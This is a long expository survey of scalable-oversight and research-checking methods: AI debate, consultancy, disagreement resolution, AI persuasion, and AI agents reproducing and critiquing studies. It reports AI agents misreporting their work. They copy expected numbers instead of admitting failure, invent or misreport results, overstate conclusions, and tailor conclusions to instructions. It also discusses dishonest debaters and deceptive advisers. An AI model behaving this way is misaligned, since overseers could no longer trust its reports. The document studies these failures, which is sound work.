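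If the researchers had stopped after the second study, they would have had an odd finding that had passed a fair test with a published plan. A registered report protects readers from hidden results and rewritten hypotheses, but an honest study can still produce a misleading result by chance. Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive or a methodological fault is more plausible than a psychic effect, because the deficit did not recur and no accepted theory could account for it.

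## Two AI systems arguing before a judge

The procedures described so far depend on people who know enough to design a fair test or spot a mistake. Such people may become hard to find if AI systems learn to do work that no human can check. To get round this problem, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two equally capable AI systems argue over a question, and that a person who could not have answered it alone decide which made the better case.

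### The 2018 proposal

Each system sees the question and states an answer. The two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues meant this as a training method, in which a system plays many games against a copy of itself and learns what wins.

In their example, a judge asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better to the judge until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports, but can follow each step. Each system looks for a point its opponent can't answer, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. A flaw in one argument is enough to lose the debate, so a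 debater can't hide a false claim among true ones.

The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the best strategy is to be honest, because an equally able opponent gains by exposing any falsehood. Both systems may give the same answer under the proposal, but most later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one so that researchers can measure how often the judge chooses correctly.

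A question about prime numbers shows why the assumption might hold. Suppose a debater claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million (there are 78,498). The judge can't count them, but the opponent can demand separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a half whose count is wrong, the debater has to split that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

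Irving and colleagues put this in general terms. Let H(q, x, y) equal 1 if the judge sides with the first debater after question *q*, statement *x* and reply *y*. The first debater can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is some statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can decide any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains all the problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. A judge who checks one proposed answer, with no opponent to attack it, is limited to a class called NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms.

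The proof also allows the honest debater unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) reduced this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In the original scheme, the honest debater's work could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In their scheme, it grows only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power of the size), even if the dishonest debater can do exponentially more work.

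The 2018 paper's main experiment used images of handwritten digits and no language. Two programs saw the whole image, and a third, the judge, could recognise digits from a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater had to name its false digit before the game began, much as preregistration commits researchers to their predictions. When it could change its claim during the game, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%.

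### When a lie is hard to expose

Irving and colleagues discussed at length why the idea might fail. The judge may already believe the lie, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. The debate may also be too technical or too long for the judge to follow, even if each step is simple.

Many scientific conclusions rest on several kinds of evidence, each weak by itself, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. An attack on a single weak point could then discredit a sound conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent gains only by attacking points stated too confidently, but they admit that people judge such arguments badly.

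The debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using two copies of one model ensures this, but the copies tend to make the same errors, and neither can expose a mistake it doesn't recognise.

Finally, the judge needs something to check the claims against. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

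### Consultancy and the experiments of 2024

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opponent makes a difference. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about the text, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

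The second arrangement is closer to the problem that debate is supposed to solve. People who check an advanced AI system will often have the same documents as the system and still not understand them. A good quotation can inform a judge who merely lacks the text, but it may not help one who lacks the expertise to interpret it.

### Human judges and AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden information, with 507 judges recruited online. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of opposing statements, one true and one false. Judges chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence, then read a debate and answered again. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. In every condition,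 about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general subject.

The researchers also used weaker AI models as judges. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the debate or consultancy, and a dagger marks statistically significant changes.

| Judge | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6%† |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
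| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4%† |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6%† |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5%† |

People became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy, which only made them more confident. But the debate group happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the two groups had about 92 and 80 members. With groups this small, chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time.

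Combining several judges' answers improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Most of the AI judges already knew the answers, so they had little room to improve, and the smallest model in the table scored below chance after reading the debate. To create judges that were wrong at the start, the researchers instructed some to hold a false belief. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may have kept the false belief only because they were following instructions. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

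Their results for panels of AI judges bear on correlated errors. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who held the right answer against the majority gave it up during discussion in 16.5% of cases, while judges who held a wrong answer against the majority switched to the right one in 8.6%. In panels that mixed models from different companies, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion improved accuracy. The judges in mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven brought no significant gain.

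### Letting the debaters change their minds

A debater who has to defend a fixed answer can't concede when the other side is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Their procedure borrows from human mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves. Two AI advisers who have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. In each round they discuss it, and each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker AI judge reads the exchange and decides.

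The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level. On each one, the two advisers had disagreed without being told to, and exactly one was right. The researchers tested two pairs of advisers, with two small models as judges. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
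| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Standard debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average. This comparison makes disagreement resolution look better than it was, because debate did very badly. One of the two answers was always correct, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. Judges did better when the advisers wrote separate arguments without answering each other. The better adviser alone did slightly better than any of the procedures, though a judge wouldn't know in advance which adviser that was. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with the first pair of advisers, debate beat disagreement resolution by about three points.

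The judge also had little influence on the outcome. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy almost exactly matched theirs. On about a third of the questions, both advisers had agreed on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. A person who saw only the result would see two capable systems that had examined their differences and reached the same conclusion. The researchers also assumed that the advisers were honestly trying to find the truth, but a deceptive adviser might persuade the other.

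Some of these AI advisers conceded too easily, unlike most human adversaries. GPT-4o changed its answer on 86% of its turns, and on more than a third of its turns it switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

### Arguing against a belief

In an earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model argues less well for a position it rejects. A debater who believes the false answer it defends isn't lying, so the supposed disadvantage of lying would not apply.

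The researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions to four models, five times each and again in different words. They treated a model's usual answer as its belief and kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently. The models then debated one another, with a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

All four models won more often when they defended the view they held. But when another model compared pairs of arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. When the two sides took turns in each round, the judge favoured the second speaker far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings.

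Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the assumption that lying is harder. But these questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show that debate leads to the truth. The judge was also a language model and may have shared the debaters' opinions, which would make any argument for those opinions look stronger. Even if the result holds, a debater has the advantage when it defends what it believes, so a system instructed to challenge a mistaken consensus that it accepts would be at a disadvantage.

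### Persuasion and the human judge

A skilled AI debater may also persuade people by means unrelated to being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants, on how well AI systems persuade people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again.

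The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than that. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could have been chance. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more than three times as much to charity as professional fundraisers did.

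The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

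These participants were in roughly the position of a judge in a consultancy, since they heard one side and nobody challenged it. The results are therefore a strong warning about relying on a single AI adviser and a weaker one about debate, where an equally fast opponent can point out false claims. A judge impressed by quantity could still reward the debater who makes the most claims. Under the 2018 rules, each extra claim gives the opponent something else to attack, but this discourages debaters from piling up claims only if the judge applies the rules strictly.

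The changes in opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An organiser could ask judges for a second verdict some time after the debate, to see whether they still accept the winner's case.

How well a person can argue against an AI system depends on the format. In a live exchange without limits, even a world champion would be at a disadvantage, so the condition that both sides be equally strong would not be met. A written debate with equal word limits and time to reply should be fairer. But the experiment with a slowed-down AI measured only how much each side changed people's opinions. The human and AI persuaders never argued with each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person could catch an AI's false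 claim and explain the error to a judge.

### A verdict or new data

AI debate, like adversarial collaboration, gives opponents a reason to look for each other's mistakes, but it ends with a judgement on arguments instead of new data. Debaters can use only what is already known or what they can work out. Many scientific disputes continue because nobody has done the decisive experiment, and in those cases the judge can only guess.

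Before the first Linda experiment, Kahneman and Hertwig both wrongly predicted that the phrase "who are" would remove the conjunction effect. In a debate, neither side would have questioned that prediction, so the debate would have missed the error. The judge would also have had to choose a winner, whereas Mellers, as arbiter, did not choose one.

Nobody in a debate needs to concede, because the judge decides the outcome. A debate also takes minutes, whereas the consciousness project took seven years, so it is quick enough to use before an experiment. Jiang and colleagues' advisers search for the crux of a disagreement, which the parties to an adversarial collaboration also have to find first. If the crux is a factual question that nobody has tested, researchers, or AI systems able to run new tests, know what to test next.

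An adversarial collaboration can also leave later critics more to check than a debate does. Arslan and Bennedsen could reanalyse the data behind the joint article on income and happiness. Someone who distrusts the outcome of a debate can give the transcript to another judge, but that judge will see only the points the two debaters raised.

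## AI systems as critics of research claims

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and search the web by itself. A debater can only argue, but an agent can go back to the data to rerun an analysis or try a different method, and it can look for studies that contradict a result. This costs far less than paying critics, as the Red Team Challenge did, although an agent can produce doubtful claims just as cheaply.

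### Tests built to break a claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) compares analysing data with writing software. A coding agent runs its program, sees which tests fail and fixes the code, so each round rules out some wrong programs. An agent analysing an existing dataset gets no such correction. It can change which participants it includes, which variables it adjusts for and which statistical model it fits, and each change may produce another plausible result. Ruling any of these out requires new evidence, ideally from an experiment in which rival explanations predict different outcomes.

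Human researchers have always been able to analyze the same data in many ways, but lack of time limited how many they could try. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and 20 human teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agent averaged 53 estimates per attempt, and the teams averaged 16. Journals still prefer positive results, and a researcher with an agent has many more chances to find one. Fa and Culjak expect such findings to accumulate faster than anyone can check them.

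In one demonstration, researchers gave two agents the same data from a 2017–2018 US health survey. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first reported that for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre, scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported practically no difference (p = 0.855).

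These results conflict less than they seem to. On the first agent's scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That interval included the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first had found. The effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. But each report on its own would have led a reader to a clear conclusion, and the two conclusions would have differed.

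Fa and Culjak's remedy is to use the agents to attack claims as well as to make them.

1. Researchers treat any claim that an agent has drawn from existing data as a hypothesis until an experiment supports it.
2. The agent that did the analysis then acts as its critic and lists other explanations, such as a third factor that affects both variables, a biased selection of participants, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice of method.
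3. For each explanation, the agent runs a check that the claim should fail if that explanation is right.
4. The authors publish the best attempt to break the claim along with the claim itself.
5. Journals require data and code that run, and encourage reviewers to set an agent of their own to break the main claim.
6. Agents also help to design new experiments that could tell the explanations apart.

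Scientists have long known that they should test their claims this way, but each check took time they could have spent writing the next paper. An agent can run the checks as easily as it ran the analysis, so Fa and Culjak think researchers no longer have much excuse for skipping them.

The POPPER system already does part of this. Its agent tests a hypothesis in several ways, one after another, and converts each p-value into an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. The product of the e-values measures the combined evidence. If there is no effect, this product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the agent can keep testing without inflating the risk of a false positive. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER validates hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time. However, it can only analyse existing databases, not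 run physical experiments.

The vitamin D test also exposes a weakness in the proposal. The second agent, acting as an adversarial critic, was told to make a finding disappear and found a defensible analysis in which it did. A failed check therefore means little unless both sides have agreed beforehand which checks count, as the parties to an adversarial collaboration do. Fa and Culjak propose no such agreement. They also let the same agent make the claim and criticise it, though it may overlook the same problem both times.

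### Reproducing published results

The simplest check on a published analysis is to rerun its code on its data and see whether the numbers match. Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, did this for 110 recent articles in leading journals that require authors to share both, and reproduced more than 85% of the claims. When they made reasonable changes to the analyses, known as robustness checks, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant. Critics can therefore find many problems in published work, even at journals with strict rules.

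Abel Brodeur led an experiment on whether AI helps people assess the reproducibility of research. The results first appeared in a discussion paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), and then in a journal article, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026).

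At seven events in 2024, the organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science article, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT, without reading the article, data or code themselves. Errors counted as major if they could affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in constructing the main variable.

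| Outcome | No AI (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). The experiment did not establish why. In later discussions, members of AI-assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small tasks and still needed human expertise to spot subtle errors. The main problem with the AI-led teams was that they missed real errors, though they did not raise significantly more false alarms than the other teams.

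The AI-led figures are now mostly of historical interest because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 articles, with no human help. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and OpenAI's Codex 62.1%. Claude Code reproduced every selected result for 78% of the articles, and Codex for 36%. These scores are not directly comparable with the 37% above, because Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing.

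Those ten impossible tasks are the most relevant to criticism. Given only the data and code, both agents recognised all ten as impossible. When the researchers added the published article, Claude Code's score fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the article instead of reporting that they could not produce it. Ten tasks are a small sample, but the result suggests that an AI critic should do its own analysis before it sees the answer it is checking.

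In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), an AI system repeated the analysis in a 1996 article about as well as a human team that had spent roughly 45 hours on it. The system was slightly less accurate on some demographic variables but better at recovering the article's main finding. The comparison covered only one article.

Reproducing a number is easier than interpreting it. In the immigration study, the researchers ran Claude Code 20 times with neutral instructions, and it concluded in 10% of the runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When they told it to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the figure rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. It had left out the rule for how many significant estimates would count as support. Anyone who checked only the numbers would have missed the change. A written decision rule, of the kind a registered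 report requires, would expose the omission.

AI critics can also help experts decide which findings to check. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a system that recovered 77.4% of the claims in 20 studies based on a US cancer registry. It then tested whether 579 fully reproduced findings held up under other reasonable analyses and flagged 55 of them. Experts examined ten of these and saw no consequential problem in nine, but the tenth needed further investigation. One useful warning in ten may be worth an expert's time in cancer research. These figures do not measure how many problems the system missed.

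Expert time is limited. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes a small pilot that asked teams to write an empirical paper with AI tools under deadline pressure. The tools produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, and private AI sessions made it harder for members to understand one another's work.

### Checking claims against the literature

A challenger also needs to know what the consensus is. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could work it out from published research. The test used 718 one-sentence claims from five expert-maintained databases, for example that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. The systems could answer that the literature supported or refuted each claim, or that they were uncertain.

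The researchers' own system, ProClaim, writes each relevant fact and its source to a file outside the model's working text. After each search, a separate judge decides whether the system has enough evidence or should keep looking. The table shows the percentage of each of four systems' answers that matched the experts' verdicts. All four used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and uncertain answers counted as mismatches.

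| Subject of the claims | Number | Model alone, no search | Claude Code | Codex | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling (SIGNOR) | 101 | 63 | 83 | 86 | 80 |
| Signals between cells (ConnectomeDB) | 305 | 53 | 74 | 74 | 78 |
| Gene regulation (ExTRI) | 125 | 21 | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Planets around other stars (NASA) | 102 | 7 | 55 | 57 | 66 |
| Nuclear physics (NUBASE) | 85 | 5 | 22 | 19 | 52 |

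The model alone did so badly on the last three subjects partly because Ai and colleagues had removed claims that a model could answer from memory. ProClaim's advantage came mainly from astronomy and nuclear physics, and the general-purpose agents did better on two of the three sets of molecular biology claims.

The systems tended to treat missing evidence as evidence against a claim. Ai and colleagues gave the model one expert-chosen abstract for each of the 406 claims about signalling, and its answers matched the experts' verdicts 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from an ordinary search, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both cases the model rejected too many claims because it found no explicit support for them. An AI challenger that did this would dispute sound claims because few people had written about them.

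The test rewards agreement with the experts, so a system that correctly doubted a mistaken consensus would lose marks. It also includes some claims that experts once accepted and later rejected, such as reports of planets that turned out not to exist. To get these right, a system has to recognize that experts have changed their minds, but it doesn't have to find the error itself.

### Human experts reject AI-written research

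People can also review research by AI systems, as Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues arranged in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The people who had spent months on each question then reviewed what the agents wrote.

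One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer match the kind it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents searched the literature, fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 6, as they would at a conference, and gave the persona paper 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

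The reviewers objected to the reasoning more than the engineering. In the second project, the agent tried six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then claimed in a paper that no method of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failures do not show that every attempt must fail.

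The agents had also received AI reviews, from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and from outside reviewing tools. The copy never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, including hand-picked test cases and overstated conclusions, but it listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

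Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in similar ways. Two questions are still a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. The researchers disclosed that some of them were known to doubt that AI would soon improve itself without human help. They published the expert reviews and invited other specialists to judge. For the project that is now public, they also published the AI-written paper and detailed logs.

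As a way to contest AI-produced research, the exercise had critics who knew the subject thoroughly, but it had no arbiter and nobody defended the AI's papers. It also took days of each expert's time. Few questions will have a human team that has just spent months on them, and there may be no such team when a consensus rests mainly on AI work.

Human reviewers miss some errors that machines could easily find. Emami and colleagues cite a review that found 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The ACL 2026 conference reported that more than 100 of its accepted papers cited work that does not exist. A program can check whether a reference exists, but Nguyen's objections required judgement.

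### When critics make the same mistakes

Using several AI critics can compensate for the unreliability of each one, but less so when their errors are correlated. If three critics each miss a given flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when they always miss it together.

Most real groups of critics probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that they act as a single critic for a share *c* of flaws and independently for the rest. The chance that all *n* critics miss a flaw is then:

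*c* × 0.2 + (1 − *c*) × 0.2ⁿ

| Share of flaws on which the critics act as one (*c*) | All 3 critics miss the flaw | All 10 critics miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Even a little overlap removes most of the benefit of a large panel. With *c* at 10%, adding critics cannot reduce the risk below 2%.

Chang and Chang (2026) argue in *TRACE* that repeated answers from one language model may overlap heavily because the model favours familiar continuations of a text, whether or not the evidence supports them. Its agreement with itself may therefore reflect its training more than the world. They suggest assigning the model an opposing role to make different answers more likely, but they support these claims with argument rather than measurement.

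Critics built on different models can be wrong about the same claims. Ai and colleagues tested one system that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search for papers in several steps and another that gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash five abstracts. On the nuclear physics claims, each gave the wrong verdict about 80% of the time. Both must therefore have been wrong on at least about 60% of those claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict because there were only two definite verdicts. Someone who saw only that the systems agreed could have mistaken this for independent confirmation of a false verdict.

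The overlap does not prove that the models share a blind spot, because two independent critics with the same error rates would both be wrong on 64% of the claims. The claims were also unusually hard, since the researchers had removed those that a model could answer from memory. A more likely cause is that both systems searched the same database of papers, Semantic Scholar, and treated a lack of support as a refutation. Critics therefore need to use different evidence as well as different models.

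Two other measurements suggest that models share habits to some extent. In the immigration study, Claude Code and Codex produced estimates close to those of the human teams for most outcomes. Both differed from the human teams on only one outcome, a combined scale of support for social policy, and they differed in the same direction. The researchers suspect that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of survey questions than the human teams did. This may be a shared preference more than an error, but a panel of the two agents would not have revealed it. In the debate experiments, panels that mixed models from different companies corrected their mistaken members more often than panels of one model did.

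Checking by the same model can still be useful. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which an assistant agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge, which had been told to verify the assistants' work, caught all five. Comparing a reported result with an experiment's records is a different task from judging whether the experiment was worth running. People can also deliberately mislead AI reviewers, which is another reason several of them may accept the same bad paper.

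### Proofs that a machine can check

Some mathematical claims can be checked in a way that avoids this problem. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The check does not depend on whether anyone finds the proof convincing, so it works even if the proof's author and reviewers share a blind spot. People must still confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means, but reading one statement is much easier than checking a long proof.

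In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, which a program can check. OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A mathematician who refereed one manuscript a day would need about two years to read them all, so the Lean proofs save a great deal of work. A challenger can best begin with the manuscripts that lack them, because an objection to the reasoning is much more likely to succeed there.

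Results without formal proofs need the same review as any other paper. Reviewers could use AI systems to look for gaps, but a system built on the model that wrote the proof might accept the same faulty step. The surest check is to formalise the proof, which either produces a version that a proof-checking program accepts or shows where the argument fails.

Most scientific claims cannot be checked this way. A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that vitamin D affects mood or that a survey question measures what it is meant to measure. For such claims, Fa and Culjak's final step, a new experiment, takes the place of the proof checker, though its result can still be wrong by chance or because of a design flaw.

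## A procedure for contesting a consensus produced by AI

Adversarial collaboration, red-team review and registered reports would each help in part to contest a conclusion that rests mainly on the work of AI systems. None was designed for this purpose, and there is no well-documented case of anyone using them this way.

| | Adversarial collaboration | Red-team review | Registered report | AI debate |
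|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | A rival whom the defenders accept as a partner | People the organiser recruits | Anyone whose plan passes Stage 1 | The system assigned to the other side |
| Who picks the critics | The parties, or occasionally an editor | The organiser, sometimes by lot | Challengers volunteer; the editor picks the reviewers | Whoever runs the debate |
| What the rules settle in advance | The test and each side's predictions | The fee and the grades of error | The design, the analysis and the promise to publish | The question, the length of each turn and usually the two answers |
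| Who judges | An arbiter rules on procedure; readers judge the theories | An arbiter grades each reported error | Reviewers judge the plan, then whether the authors followed it | A person or an AI system picks a winner |
| Who pays | The parties' funders | The organiser | The challenger or a funder | Whoever runs the debate |
| What changes in the record | A joint article appears | The journal may correct the original article | The result appears, whatever it is | Nothing, unless somebody publishes the verdict |

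The last row matters most here, because a new article that contradicts a synthesis changes little until somebody revises the synthesis. Only a red-team review ends with a recommendation about the original work, and an editor can ignore that recommendation.

An adversarial collaboration also needs someone to defend the consensus, and nobody may feel responsible for a conclusion that hundreds of AI agents reached together. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes that conferences publish critiques of earlier papers, with the criticised authors helping to review them. This would give critics a respected place to publish, but it has the same difficulty when an AI system wrote the paper, because the system has no reputation to protect and may no longer be running.

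### Disputes that no experiment can settle

New data would not answer an objection to a definition or a chain of reasoning. The philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller wrote their template for theoretical adversarial collaboration to address such disputes. It has five steps, in which an advocate defends a theory and a critic attacks it.

1. They identify the theory's weak points and try to agree on what would answer the critic or show that the theory needs revision.
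2. The critic states the strongest version of the theory and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects misunderstandings.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they apply to the agreed version.
4. The advocate answers them using only ideas from the theory's published literature. The pair repeat steps 3 and 4 as often as necessary.
5. Either the critic concedes that an objection does not force a revision, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs new ideas.

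The critic's concession counts as a result only if the advocate's defence was new and not obvious. If the advocate can easily answer every objection, the pair have nothing to publish yet. A neutral mediator is optional.

McQueen and Müller developed the template in two projects, swapping roles between them. In one, McQueen defended a proposal that links consciousness to the collapse of quantum states, and a third researcher mediated. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, describe the other, in which Müller defended his theory, Algorithmic Idealism. McQueen believes in a physical world that exists independently of observers. Müller holds that a person at any moment is a pattern of information, called a self state, and that the physical world emerges from such patterns. In a simplified version, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and each new moment adds a digit.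 The chance that digit *b* follows string *x* is:

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

Here P(x) is the chance that a computer running a random program produces a string that begins with *x*. Short programs are the most likely to be chosen, so the next moment will probably continue the patterns of the earlier ones.

Müller's main argument was that this solves the Boltzmann brain problem. In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations would produce brains with false memories of an ordinary life, and these would vastly outnumber ordinary people. Anyone who counts observers should then conclude that they are probably such a brain, but in that case their knowledge of the physics behind the argument is also a false memory. On Müller's theory, the count is irrelevant because people should expect whatever best continues their present state, which is an ordinary day and not sudden disintegration.

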